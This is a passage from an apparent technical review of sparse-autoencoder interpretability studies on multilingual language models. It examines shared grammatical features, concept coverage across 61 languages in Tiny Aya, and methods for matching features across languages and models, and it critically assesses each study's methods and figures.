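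For each model, they trained an SAE on the residual stream at layer 16, in the middle of the network, with 32,768 features, eight times the activation's dimension. They used gated SAEs, which avoid shrinkage by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. They trained on 250 million tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English. The Llama SAE still reconstructs other languages fairly well. Its loss score is 0.93 on English and French, 0.88 on Japanese, 0.85 on Turkish and 0.81 on Chinese.

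Brinkmann and colleagues used minimal pairs only in the second stage of their study. To find the features, they used ordinary sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection in which linguists have marked the grammar of every word. For each language and grammatical concept, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a sentence contains, say, a past-tense verb. They then looked for the features that most influenced the probe's prediction.

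They estimated this influence with attribution patching, a method that multiplies the change in a feature's strength by the slope of the output. The method is an approximation when many layers lie between the feature and the output. Here the probe and the SAE use the same layer, and the probe is linear in the sum of the activations over all tokens, so one can write a feature's contribution to the probe's logit exactly:

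$$c_i = (w\cdot v_i)\sum_t f_i(x_t)$$

In this formula, *w* is the probe's weight vector, $v_i$ is the feature's direction and $f_i(x_t)$ is its strength on token *t*. If $w\cdot v_i$ is 0.3 and the feature is active on two tokens with strengths of 4 and 6, it adds 3 to the logit. If the sentence's total logit is 1, removing the feature lowers the probe's predicted probability from 73 to 12 percent.

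### How much of the grammar is shared

Brinkmann and colleagues kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared the lists across languages. For some concepts, the overlap reached a Jaccard similarity of 50 percent, or about 21 of the 32 features. Two random lists from a dictionary of this size would share 0.03 features on average. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. The overlap was larger for concepts that occur in many languages, such as grammatical number, and was mostly similar in the two models.

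The probe adds up activations, so longer sentences give it larger vectors. Longer sentences are also more likely to contain a plural noun or a past-tense verb, so features that merely track length could have entered the lists in every language. Such features can't make up most of the lists, though, because the sets of multilingual features for different concepts overlap by only 13.9 percent on average. The overlap for masculine gender and singular number is 40.6 percent, as expected in languages where a single ending marks both.

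The SAEs' training text is a more serious concern. An SAE trained on mostly English text is unlikely to learn a feature for Turkish case endings, so the Turkish probe's influence has to fall on features learned from English. This could increase the measured sharing. Because both SAEs were trained on the same collection, it could also make the two models look more alike than they are.

Brinkmann and colleagues then removed features and measured how often the probes were still right. They call a feature multilingual if it is on the list for at least two languages, so one shared only by Spanish and Portuguese qualifies. Removing all multilingual features from Llama reduced average accuracy to 61 percent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the top quarter, ranked by number of languages and strength of effect, reduced it to 64 percent. The probes therefore depend mostly on a few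 widely shared features. Unlike the ablations of language-specific features in Gemma, this experiment did not measure any change in the model's predictions.

### Changing the grammar of a translation

The second stage tests the model itself. Brinkmann and colleagues wrote minimal pairs for tense, gender and number in English, French and German, and for tense and number in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. As the model translated these sentences, they held one feature at a multiple of the highest activation it had reached on 20 million tokens of multilingual web text. They made this edit only at the last token in each generation step and kept the SAE's reconstruction error.

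A translation counted as changed if the probe classified it differently from the translation produced without the edit. Editing one feature was often enough, for example to turn a masculine pronoun into a feminine one, but for some concepts it often was not. The same plural feature could produce plural verbs in different languages. Brinkmann and colleagues tested 64 examples in each setting and show the success rates only in charts. The edits rarely changed how the probes for other concepts classified the translations.

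These results are close to a best case because the researchers picked each feature by hand from the multilingual ones, tried several multiples, and had to tune the strength separately for different concepts and languages. Some edits produced nonsense, which could also change a probe's answer. Some features with a large effect on a probe also had little effect on what the model wrote. A model can evidently use a feature to represent the plural in a sentence it reads without using that feature to write plurals.

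### An inventory of 145 phenomena in English and Chinese

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond number, gender and tense, which are a small part of grammar. It covers 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 for English and 46 for Chinese, ranging from word endings and passive sentences to metaphor and politeness. For each phenomenon, it uses pairs of sentences, one that contains the phenomenon and one that doesn't. The researchers wrote five pairs per phenomenon by hand, had language models expand these to 50, and then edited and checked the result.

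They ran the pairs through Llama 3.1 8B and a published set of TopK SAEs, one for each of its 32 layers, with 128 active features per token. Let $Z^{(1)}$ be 1 if a feature is on in the sentence with the phenomenon and 0 if it is off, and let $Z^{(0)}$ be the same for the other sentence. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the phenomenon turns the feature on, and the probability of necessity is the chance that removing the phenomenon turns it off:

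$$PS=\Pr\big[Z^{(1)}=1\mid Z^{(0)}=0\big],\qquad PN=\Pr\big[Z^{(0)}=0\mid Z^{(1)}=1\big]$$

A feature for the passive might, for example, be on only in the passive sentence in 36 of the 50 pairs, in both sentences in 5, in neither in 8, and only in the active sentence in 1. It is off in 44 of the active sentences, and adding the passive turns it on in 36 of them, so *PS* is 36/44, or 0.82. It is on in 41 of the passive sentences, and removing the passive turns it off in 36 of them, so *PN* is 36/41, or 0.88. Jing and colleagues combine the two scores using their harmonic mean, here 0.85, which is high only if both scores are high.

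A feature counts as "on" if its strength is at least its median over the whole corpus. Taken literally, this rule can't produce the published scores. Most SAE features are inactive on most text, so their median strength is zero. Since no strength is below zero, these features would be on in every sentence. The calculation probably used the median of the nonzero strengths or some other positive cut-off.

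For each phenomenon and layer, GPT-4o examined the ten features with the highest combined scores and kept those that seemed to represent the phenomenon. The averages for the selected features were:

| Type of phenomenon | Language | Sufficiency | Necessity | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word structure | English | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Word structure | Chinese | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Sentence structure | English | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
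| Sentence structure | Chinese | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Meaning | English | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Meaning | Chinese | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Use in context | English | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Use in context | Chinese | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Chinese scores higher than English on sentence structure and lower on everything else. The difference is largest for word structure, which Chinese has little of. All the scores are probably somewhat too high, because the same 50 pairs were used to both choose and score the features.

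Jing and colleagues don't report how many of the 145 phenomena had a matching feature, so their averages don't measure concept coverage. The averages presumably leave out any phenomenon for which GPT-4o accepted no feature. The closest figure comes from a check of GPT-4o's judgments by three linguists. GPT-4o accepted 130 of 290 candidate features and the linguists accepted 121, and they agreed on 279 of the 290. Jing and colleagues describe the linguists as more lenient, but the linguists were stricter by these counts. They rejected ten features that GPT-4o had accepted and accepted only one that it had rejected.

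A harder test of three features used sentences containing related phenomena. The past-tense feature was active in all 80 past-tense sentences and in none of the sentences with words ending in *-er*, *-ing*, *-less* or *-ness*. Features for contrast and for intransitive verbs did almost as well. This is much better evidence than a comparison with random negatives, but none of the four control endings looks like a past tense. Phrases such as "a painted door" would have shown whether the feature responds to past time or only to the letters *-ed*.

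### Whether the selected features control the output

To test causation, Jing and colleagues set a feature to 10 or to 0 while the model wrote, and asked GPT-4o whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent. Random features from the same layer served as controls. The percentages are success rates:

| Feature and layer | Strengthened | Control | Removed | Control | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
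| Past tense, 8 | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 | 8.3 |
| Linking verb, 18 | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 | 22.9 |
| Causality, 22 | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 | 12.0 |
| Simile, 26 | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 | 6.9 |
| Politeness, 31 | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 | 46.9 |

They conclude that all the tested features have clear causal effects. The results for strengthening a feature support this in most cases, but removing a feature beat the control by a wide margin only for politeness. The paper mentions 50 experiments per feature, yet all twenty percentages are multiples of 4, as they would be with 25 outputs. Removing the past-tense feature may therefore have beaten the control by only one text.

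The combined score is also flawed because it can rise as an effect goes further in the wrong direction. The score is the harmonic mean of two effects, each the difference from the control after rescaling. When an effect goes in the wrong direction, as the effect of removing the simile feature did, the formula replaces it with half its absolute size. If that effect had been ten times as large, the simile feature's score would have risen from 6.9 to about 42.

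Jing and colleagues print only English prompts and outputs for these tests. They compare English and Chinese separately, using 24 sets of phenomena that have the same function in both languages. For each layer, they calculate the share of the English features that also appear among the Chinese ones. The overlap is higher for meaning and use in context than for word and sentence structure, and higher in the first 16 layers than in the last 16.

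This seems to conflict with the widely shared grammatical features that Brinkmann and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different concepts and measured overlap differently. Brinkmann and colleagues probed for concepts that each language marks and that linguists had annotated, whereas Chinese does not inflect for number, gender or tense. A model is more likely to use the same feature for a concept that French, German and Turkish all mark with endings than for an English ending and its rough functional equivalent in Chinese. If English has three features for a phenomenon and Chinese has those three plus seven others, the overlap in *LinguaLens* is 100 percent, but dividing by the number of Chinese features would make it 30 percent.

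### Averaging over translations

The reverse design keeps the concept constant and changes the language. In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) expected features active on both an English text and its translation to represent the meaning without the grammar of either language.

O'Reilly and colleagues built their texts from 16 ontologies, formal descriptions of a subject that list its concepts and how they are related. All 16 describe academic conferences, and experts had already matched 174 pairs of equivalent concepts, such as "Author" in two of them. The researchers turned each concept into a short English text, machine-translated it into French and simplified Chinese, and recorded the active SAE features in Gemma 2 2B. They kept only features active in both English and the translation, and averaged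 each feature's strength across the two languages. For example, a feature with a strength of 57.1 in English and 21.1 in Chinese gets 39.1.

They then computed how similar every two concepts were and correlated the similarity with the experts' matches:

| Features used | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| English and French | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| English and Chinese | 0.33 | 0.35 |

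Averaging with Chinese helped in both cases, but averaging with French made almost no difference for the longer texts. The improvement may not come from the change of language, because requiring a feature to be active on two texts removes unstable features of every kind, and two English paraphrases might do that equally well. The translations were also poor. In one Chinese text, "subclass" became 子阶级, which uses the word for a social class.

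The surviving features give little support to the idea of purer meaning. For "Author", the average of the longer English and Chinese texts contains three features, whose automatic labels refer to the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". The labels could be wrong, but nothing about these features suggests authorship.

### Stereotypes in English and Japanese

Social concepts are harder to pair across languages than grammatical ones. *Investigating Gender Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models Using Sparse Auto-Encoders* (Abe, Han and Miyao, 2025), a paper for Japan's national AI conference, tested multilingual models on English and Japanese texts that either follow or go against a gender stereotype. It selected the features that responded differently to the two kinds of text and compared them across the languages. The results indicate that the models encode gender bias in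 different places for each language.

That conclusion could matter to anyone who hopes that removing a bias in English will also remove it in Japanese. But the features may differ even if the models don't store the same stereotype twice. English marks gender mainly with "he" and "she", while Japanese often omits pronouns and can show a speaker's gender through the word for "I" or a sentence-ending particle. A feature that separates the English texts may respond to a pronoun that has no counterpart in the Japanese ones. The stereotypes may also differ between the two cultures.

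*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines the same problem in features that researchers chose by contrasting reasoning with other text. It argues that a difference in activation is not enough to show that a feature represents reasoning, since the feature may respond to a cue that merely accompanies reasoning. It uses a language model to write counterexamples that separate the cue from the reasoning. For gender bias, such counterexamples could include sentences with the same pronouns but no stereotype, written separately for each language.

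### One word with two meanings

PS-Eval, the test in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, uses 1,112 pairs of English contexts for GPT-2 small. Both contexts in a pair contain the same word, such as "space", which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. Minegishi and colleagues find the feature that activates most strongly on the word in each context. It should be the same feature when the meanings match and a different one when they don't.

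Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. An SAE that picked a new feature at random each time would get a perfect specificity of 1, but its recall would be close to 0 and its accuracy about 0.5. Minegishi and colleagues therefore recommend accuracy or F1 when a single score is needed. Basic ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although the latter two are designed to improve the balance between sparsity and reconstruction.

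Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning. The underlying word-sense data has a multilingual version, so one could repeat the test in other languages. But PS-Eval uses only single-token words, which would leave few words to test in a language whose words the tokenizer usually splits.

### When a translated pair is no longer minimal

Translating pairs into another language seems an easy way to extend these tests, but the translated sentences may differ in more or less than the chosen concept. The number pairs that Brinkmann and colleagues used show this well:

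| Language | Singular | Plural | What changes before the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The scientist discovers | The scientists discover | the noun's ending |
| French | Le docteur est | Les docteurs sont | the article and the noun's ending |
| German | Der Schauspieler ist | Die Schauspieler sind | the article only |

In German, the only sign of the plural is *die*, which is also the feminine singular article, so a feature that separates the German pair might respond to gender. In Turkish, the plural subject *hemşireler* ("nurses") appears with the plural predicate *değiller* ("are not"), but speakers can also use the singular *değil* after a plural subject, so a model that gives the singular a higher probability there hasn't made a mistake.

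The gender pairs replace Sam with Sarah or Louis with Charlotte, which changes the person as well as the gender. Using many names reduces this problem, as long as they aren't all more common in one kind of text.

Even pairs written directly in one language can contain errors. Jing and colleagues require both sentences to be grammatical, but one of their published examples changes "stabilize the situation" to "stable the situation", and another removes "the" from "the blue notebook". A feature that responds to grammatical errors would change its activity in every such pair, so it could pass the first filter for verb endings or for known information. That filter uses the size of the difference in activity and ignores its direction, although the later sufficiency and necessity scores favour features that are active on the correct sentence.

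### Concepts without an equivalent

Some pairs have no translation. Chinese verbs have no past-tense form, but a translator can add a time word such as "yesterday" or the particle 了, which marks an event as completed, even one in the future. A pair with and without 了 therefore tests completion, not past time. *LinguaLens* includes both the English plural ending and the Chinese 们. English requires the plural in "three students", but Chinese uses 们 mainly with words for people and normally omits it after a number. If the two have separate features, the model may have represented a real difference between them.

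The choice of concepts also affects how much sharing across languages a study can find. Brinkmann and colleagues included only concepts annotated in at least six of their 23 languages. This makes comparison possible, but it favours categories that many languages have. Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese need a classifier between a number and a noun, as in Chinese 三本书 ("three books"), where 本 is the classifier for books. If classifiers were annotated in only these four languages, the rule would exclude them, however clearly the model represented them in each language.

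The separate Chinese list in *LinguaLens* is an improvement, with entries for phrases with classifiers, particles that express the speaker's attitude, and sentences that start with their topic. But it has one entry for all tense and aspect markers, while the English list has at least ten. It also has no entry for the 把 construction, which puts the object before the verb and is a standard topic in Chinese textbooks. Researchers using a list that covers English in more detail will find more English features, even in a model that represents both languages equally well.

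Sentence pairs based on English can miss concepts that English verbs don't mark, such as politeness in Japanese. 食べる and 食べます both mean "eat", but the second is polite. They make an almost ideal minimal pair because only the politeness differs. Both have the same English translation, so someone starting from English sentences would probably not think to write the pair. Korean verb endings also mark politeness, so pairs written originally in Japanese and Korean could test whether a model has one politeness feature for both languages.

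## Concept coverage across 61 languages in Tiny Aya

Sentence pairs can show whether a dictionary has a feature for one chosen concept. Coverage is how much of a whole language the dictionary represents. Researchers measure it in at least three ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Three meanings of coverage

Inventory coverage is the share of concepts on a fixed list that have a matching feature. The 145 phenomena in *LinguaLens* could serve as such a list. Coverage depends on which concepts are listed and how closely a feature has to match.

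A feature's language coverage is the share of languages in which it appears. A language's density is the average number of features active on each of its tokens, or L0 calculated for that language alone.

The table compares two invented dictionaries on 100 concepts in ten languages:

| | Dictionary A | Dictionary B |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with a matching feature | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Languages in which an average feature appears | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
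| Features active per token | 60 | 150 |

Dictionary A represents far more concepts, but it has a separate feature for each concept in each language. Dictionary B's features work in almost every language. More of them are active at once because the SAE has to combine several to rebuild a concept that has no feature of its own. B could easily seem better to someone who saw only the last two rows.

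### Tiny Aya and its four sparse autoencoders

Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* (2026), a community blog post rather than a reviewed paper, reports density and a form of language coverage for 61 languages, but not inventory coverage. Farseen Shaikh, an independent researcher, worked on it with Matthew Nguyen and Tra My Nguyen. They released their SAEs, so other researchers can check the figures.

*Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 3.35 billion parameters and was trained on 70 languages with the aim of balanced performance across them. The developers released a base model, a global variant that follows instructions in all the languages, and three regional variants. The model only partly achieves the intended balance. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Tiny Aya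 with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that it strongly favoured the languages with the most resources and did worse than the other models on languages with few or moderate resources.

Shaikh's team trained one SAE for each of the four instruction-following variants, using activations from layer 28 of 36. The training text was a balanced sample of 61 languages from CulturaX, a multilingual collection of web text. Each SAE has 16,384 features, eight times the activation's 2,048 dimensions. The team tested the SAEs on about 1,000 sentences per language from FLORES-200.

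The SAEs use BatchTopK, which applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of tokens. At an average of 64 features per token, it keeps the 6,400 largest feature strengths in a batch of 100 tokens, so one token may use 200 features and another 20. After training, the SAE must process each token separately, so it uses a fixed threshold for each feature instead, as in JumpReLU. These thresholds let through about 140 to 154 features per token instead of 64. The SAEs explain 94 to 95 percent of the variance in the activations, and almost none of their features are dead.

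### From 645 features to 90

The density figures for the global variant differ greatly between languages:

| Language | Active features per token |
|---|---|
| Irish | 645 |
| Welsh | 398 |
| Malagasy, Yoruba | 218 |
| Maltese, Polish | 215 |
| English | 143 |
| Nepali | 105 |
| Hindi | 103 |
| Marathi | 101 |
| Gujarati | 90 |

The highest figure is about seven times the lowest, or 2.4 times without Irish and Welsh. The ranking doesn't follow the amount of text available in each language. Polish, which has plenty of web text, is level with Maltese, which has little, and Hindi is near the bottom with Nepali. If the reported average of 139.6 features per token weights all 61 languages equally, Irish and Welsh raise it from about 127.

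Cohere Labs concluded that the tokenizer does not cause the differences in density. If it did, they expected density to rise as the tokenizer split a language's text into more pieces. But the rank correlation was −0.16, and the most fragmented languages, those in Indian scripts, were among the least dense.

This conclusion is too strong, because fragmentation could also lower density. A token that holds one letter carries less content than one that holds a whole word, so the model may have less to represent. The languages in Indian scripts fit that explanation well. A correlation of −0.16 across 61 languages is also compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.1, and it could combine opposite effects in different groups of languages.

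Gujarati has the fewest features per token, but it has about two and a half times as many per character as a typical European language. The post gives about 74 features per character for Gujarati, 223 for Irish and around 30 for European languages in general. Gujarati ranks higher by character because its tokens are short. The ratio of per-token to per-character counts implies that an average Gujarati token covers only about 1.2 characters, and an average Irish token about 2.9. If English is close to the European figure, its tokens cover almost 5 characters.

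Characters aren't a fair unit either, since one Chinese character often stands for a whole word. A count per sentence would be better, using parallel text such as FLORES. For example, an English sentence of 130 characters at 30 features per character has 3,900 feature activations, while a Gujarati translation of 120 characters at 74 has 8,880. The low density of Gujarati thus depends on the choice of unit, while Irish is far above the European languages both by token and by character.

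### What a high count could mean

The model may represent Irish in more detail than other languages. Irish and Welsh both change the first consonant of a word according to its grammatical context, as when Welsh *cath* ("cat") becomes *gath*, *chath* or *nghath*. The model might use additional features to represent these changes, but they seem unlikely to require hundreds of extra features on every token.

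Alternatively, the dictionary may fit Irish badly, so that many features are active but together still fail to reconstruct the activation. The SAE might also have few features suited to Irish and represent each concept by combining many weak ones. Cohere Labs leave the question open and mention redundancy and weak features as possible causes.

If weak features cause the high count, the ratios between languages depend on the SAE's thresholds, as the absolute counts do. The post advises readers to trust the ratios more because the SAE and its thresholds are the same for every language, but the same thresholds can affect two languages differently. Suppose the dictionary has a feature for an English concept but none for its Irish counterpart, and both concepts have a strength of 2. The English token has one active feature whether the thresholds are 0.3 or 0.5. If the direction of the Irish concept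 is an equal mix of 25 perpendicular features, each has a strength of 2/√25, or 0.4. The Irish token then has 25 active features and a perfect reconstruction with thresholds of 0.3, but no active features with thresholds of 0.5, so the concept is lost.

These SAEs activate more than twice as many features as their training budget allowed, so the thresholds could matter a lot. Raising the thresholds until the average number of active features is 64 again, then recalculating each language's density, would show how much of the gap remains.

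Reconstruction error for each language would show whether the dictionary fits Irish badly. The post reports explained variance only for each variant, and that average could be high even if the fit to Irish is poor. Explained variance for each language should also be calculated around that language's own mean, because differences between languages can otherwise inflate it. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 10, of which 6 comes from differences between the languages' averages, and the SAE leaves an error of 0.5. The SAE explains 95 percent of the total variance, but only 87.5 percent of the variance within languages.

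If the error were much higher on Irish than on English, poor fit would be the most likely explanation. If the two errors were similar, the dictionary would be adequate for Irish, but the high count could still reflect either a richer representation or concepts assembled from parts. Training another SAE on much more Irish text would help distinguish these explanations. If a few strong new features replaced hundreds of weak ones without raising the error, the original dictionary had lacked Irish features.

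### Universal features

Shaikh's team classified each feature by how its activity is spread across languages. A feature is language-specific if at least 60 percent of its activity is in one language, and script-specific if at least half is in one writing system. It is universal if the entropy of its activity across scripts is at least 0.70, presumably on a scale where 1 means an even spread. In the global variant, 76 percent of the features are universal, 6 percent are script-specific, 1.4 percent are language-specific, and the remaining 16 percent are mixed.

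The first version of this classification used raw activity and counted 941 features as language-specific, 752 of them to Irish. So many features are active on Irish text that even a fairly general feature can have most of its activity there, which distorted the count. The team corrected this by scaling each language's activity to the same total before comparing them.

One way to do this is to divide a feature's rate in each language by that language's density. Suppose a feature is active on 12 percent of tokens in Irish, which has a density of 645, and on 4 percent of tokens in each of two languages with a density of 143. Irish has 60 percent of the raw activity, just enough for the feature to count as Irish. Dividing by density lowers the Irish share to 25 percent. The correction reduced the number of language-specific features to 226, of which 93 were still Irish. Irish and Welsh together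 had just over half, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none.

The researchers expected most features to be shared, and they treat the 76 percent as confirmation. But a feature can count as "universal" without being active in all languages. If the texts used 16 scripts, a feature spread evenly over seven of them and absent from the other nine would pass the entropy test. The researchers acknowledge in their post that the loose thresholds also let weak features activate more widely.

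The small dictionary could also increase sharing. Its 16,384 features would give each of the 61 languages about 269 if divided equally, while the LLM-jp SAEs had twice as many features for only two main languages. A small dictionary has little room for a feature that is useful in only one of 61 languages, even if the model represents the concept clearly. Training wider SAEs on the same activations would show whether the universal share falls as the dictionary grows.

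The universal features don't necessarily have consistent meanings. One of them, feature 0, activates on ordinal numbers in six scripts, which is good evidence of a shared concept. But the researchers had Cohere's Command A model label the features in a single pass, and they warn that many labels don't match the feature's strongest example. One feature labeled "Japanese politeness" activates most strongly on a Tamil token. The researchers report no detection or fuzzing scores and vouch only for labels they checked by hand, including one for the Javanese relative pronoun *sing* and one for Nepali verb endings. Without a list of concepts or reliable labels, the study can't estimate inventory coverage.

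### Four variants of the same model

The regional variants make it possible to ask what happens inside a model when its developers specialise it for some of its languages. The model could acquire new features, or it could use the existing ones differently. The counts for the four variants are:

| Variant | Region | Language-specific | Script-specific | Universal | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
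| Global | all | 226 | 975 | 12,504 | 2,640 |
| Fire | South Asia | 233 | 717 | 12,909 | 2,504 |
| Earth | Africa and West Asia | 197 | 844 | 12,631 | 2,680 |
| Water | East and Southeast Asia | 203 | 832 | 12,518 | 2,791 |

Cohere Labs calls the four inventories nearly identical and considers this consistent with a redistribution of existing features. It notes that this isn't proof, because entries aren't matched across the four dictionaries and two variants could therefore have the same number of Thai features without sharing any. Entries aren't matched across the two Arabic SAEs either.

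The totals are closer in some columns than in others. The global variant has 36 percent more script-specific features than Fire, which is surprising because South Asia has many scripts of its own. As in the Arabic study, training SAEs from different random starts would show whether chance could explain the gap.

The team found no sign that a variant has more features for its own region. This comparison is weakest for the Earth variant, where the result means little because the SAEs' training text lacked six African languages (Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa and Zulu).

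The researchers plan to compare the base model with each variant using a crosscoder, the shared dictionary that Bayazit and colleagues used for training checkpoints. This would match features between the models, but a crosscoder can also show differences that aren't there. *ChronoLens* (2026), which studies language change, therefore trains a second crosscoder as a control, with no real difference between its conditions. A result counts only if the main crosscoder has at least twice as many condition-specific features as the control. A first test for Tiny Aya that needs less compute would be to run the global SAE on Fire's activations. If specialisation had added many new features for South Asian languages, the reconstruction error should rise more on Hindi and Gujarati than on other languages.

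### Activity and the quality of the output

Few active features in a language may not mean that the model handles it badly. The researchers examined this indirectly through Tiny Aya's Thai. The global variant writes fluent Thai but sometimes invents facts. When the researchers asked about Ayutthaya, a former Thai capital, it described an Indian television actress born in Kolkata.

They generated 30 answers to open-ended Thai prompts, and 29 of the answers stayed in Thai. They then compared how active the Thai features were with quality scores from Command A. The rank correlation was 0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.41. The interval rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. The features were about as active on the model's Thai as on the Thai sentences in FLORES, and weakened only when the model switched out of Thai.

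One would expect this result from features that identify a language. Feature 15 activates on nearly all Thai text, so it should activate on false sentences as well as true ones. The test also can't show what density means, because it compares answers within one language and tracks only Thai features. Testing whether density predicts quality would require comparing the densities of all 61 languages with the model's benchmark scores in those languages.

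The researchers did find one sign of poor output in the active features, whose entropy was lower when the model repeated itself. The correlation between entropy and the share of repeated four-token sequences was −0.41. Some of this correlation is almost automatic, since repeated text tends to activate the same features again. Entropy therefore adds little to a simple count of repetitions, and it did not reveal the false statements.

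*Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (Sin, Huseynov and Zhang, 2025) used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B to compare how strongly features activate across languages, rather than the number of features. Average activation strength in Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi was up to 26 percent lower than in languages with more training text. The gap was largest at layer 6 and narrowed to 20 percent by layer 25. Languages with weaker activations also had lower benchmark scores.

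The method favours languages that resemble English. Sin and colleagues collected the English phrases that activated each feature most strongly, then used small translation models to translate them into nine languages. A feature that responds to English wording will activate less on any translation, and bad translations will weaken it further. The difference in activation may therefore reflect distance from English or translation errors as well as how well Gemma handles the language.

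Sin and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to bring its activations closer to those for English. At layer 20, activations rose by 88 percent in Malayalam, but accuracy on a science test rose only from 26.3 to about 27.8 percent. Most of the questions have four answer choices, so both scores are close to what guessing would give. Weak activations may therefore cause little of the poor performance that accompanies them.

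### Shared features at different depths in Gemma 2 2B

The Tiny Aya figures come from a single layer, so they can't show where in the model sharing is greatest. In *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained multilingual SAEs on layers 5, 13 and 21 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. They computed the entropy of each feature's activity over English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese.

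Shared features dominated the early layer. The middle layer had both shared features and features specific to each of the five languages. Harrasse and colleagues therefore reject the idea that the middle layers are centred on English. Their summary doesn't cover layer 21, the layer closest in relative depth to Tiny Aya's layer 28.

*Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* also tested Arabic on a task in which the model must identify who receives something. For example, the correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Gemma's accuracy in Arabic was only 50 percent, which the paper attributes to sparse feature activation and to a tokenizer that breaks Arabic words into fragments. Adding a direction computed from the same task in another language, such as French, improved the result. The paper therefore treats sparse activation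 as a weakness, but its meaning in Tiny Aya is unknown.

The group's next study, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025), found a different pattern. The researchers trained small models on the same five languages, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text. They used cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder's features predict the output of the MLP blocks at the same layer and all later ones. In the 12-layer models, the early and late layers were mostly language-specific, and the middle layers were the most shared. A model trained without any English showed the same pattern, with sharing highest at layers 5 and 6.

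The two studies agree that sharing doesn't depend on English, but they disagree about the early layers. Some of the disagreement may come from how they average features, since the later study weights each feature by how often it is active. Suppose one feature is active on 20 percent of tokens in a single language, with an entropy of 0, and nine features are each active on 1 percent of tokens and evenly shared, with an entropy of 1. The simple average is 0.9, but the weighted average is only 0.31. Weighting can therefore make a layer look mostly language-specific even when most of its features are shared.

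The depth of the first measurement may matter too, because layer 5 of Gemma's 26 layers already follows several layers of processing. In the 12-layer models, the tokenizer often split Arabic words into small pieces, even though it had been balanced across the five languages, and the layers up to layer 3 recombined them. An SAE trained on a later layer would miss much of this process. It is also uncertain which features in early layers count as shared, because many mixed features in the lower layers of LLM-jp combine unrelated words.

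### Matching features across separate models

When one model learns many languages, they share its parameters and often parts of its vocabulary, so they are likely to share some features too. In *Linguistic Universals*, Zhou and Salhan (2025) propose to test whether the same features appear when each language has its own model. They plan to use Goldfish, a family of monolingual models for 350 languages, and to train a separate SAE for each layer of each model. The three-page paper describes the method and what they expect to find, but reports no results.

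Because the dictionaries have no common numbering, Zhou and Salhan would match features by behaviour. They would run parallel sentences from FLORES-200 through every model and compute the correlation between each feature in one language and each feature in another. A matching algorithm then pairs the features one to one so that the total correlation is as high as possible. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between features *i* and *j*, *M* is the set of matched pairs and *K* is the number of features in each dictionary, the alignment score is

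$$\text{Align}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)\in M} C_{ij}.$$

Even unrelated features would get a positive score, since the algorithm picks the best pairs from many candidates. Zhou and Salhan therefore propose three baselines, but only one tests for chance matches. Shuffling the order of the features before matching has no effect, because the algorithm finds the same pairs. Matching a model with a shuffled copy of itself gives a perfect score, which is a ceiling. The useful baseline shuffles the sentences, so that it compares each feature's activity in one language with its activity on unrelated sentences in the other.

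Zhou and Salhan would then join the matched features into clusters and define a cluster's coverage as the share of languages in it. A cluster counts as universal if it includes at least 50, 75 or 90 percent of the languages. They expect to find universal features for punctuation, numerals and similar elements. But the method would need a minimum correlation for a match, because the algorithm gives every feature a partner in every other language. If all matches counted as links, every cluster would contain all the languages, and coverage would be 100 percent even if the dictionaries had nothing in common.

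A larger team including both researchers has since compared Goldfish models for nine languages, using whole activations instead of SAE features (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*). They used CKA, which measures whether sentences that are close together in one model are also close together in another. At the last layer, CKA averaged 0.78 for parallel sentences and 0.17 when they shuffled the pairing. They also found high values between five larger models from different research groups. One of these, Minerva-1B, is the Italian model that Bondielli and colleagues studied, and its CKA with an English model was 0.82.

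The team then looked for a rotation that would turn one Goldfish model's activations into another's. With the rotation, the nearest sentence in the target language was the correct translation 89 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent without it. They also copied the English model's activation for one country, such as France, into another language's model as it processed a prompt about a different country. This made the copied country's capital more likely in 66 to 85 percent of cases, compared with about 50 percent for a random activation. The paper calls this flipping the prediction, but it counts any case in which the probability of the copied country's capital rises.

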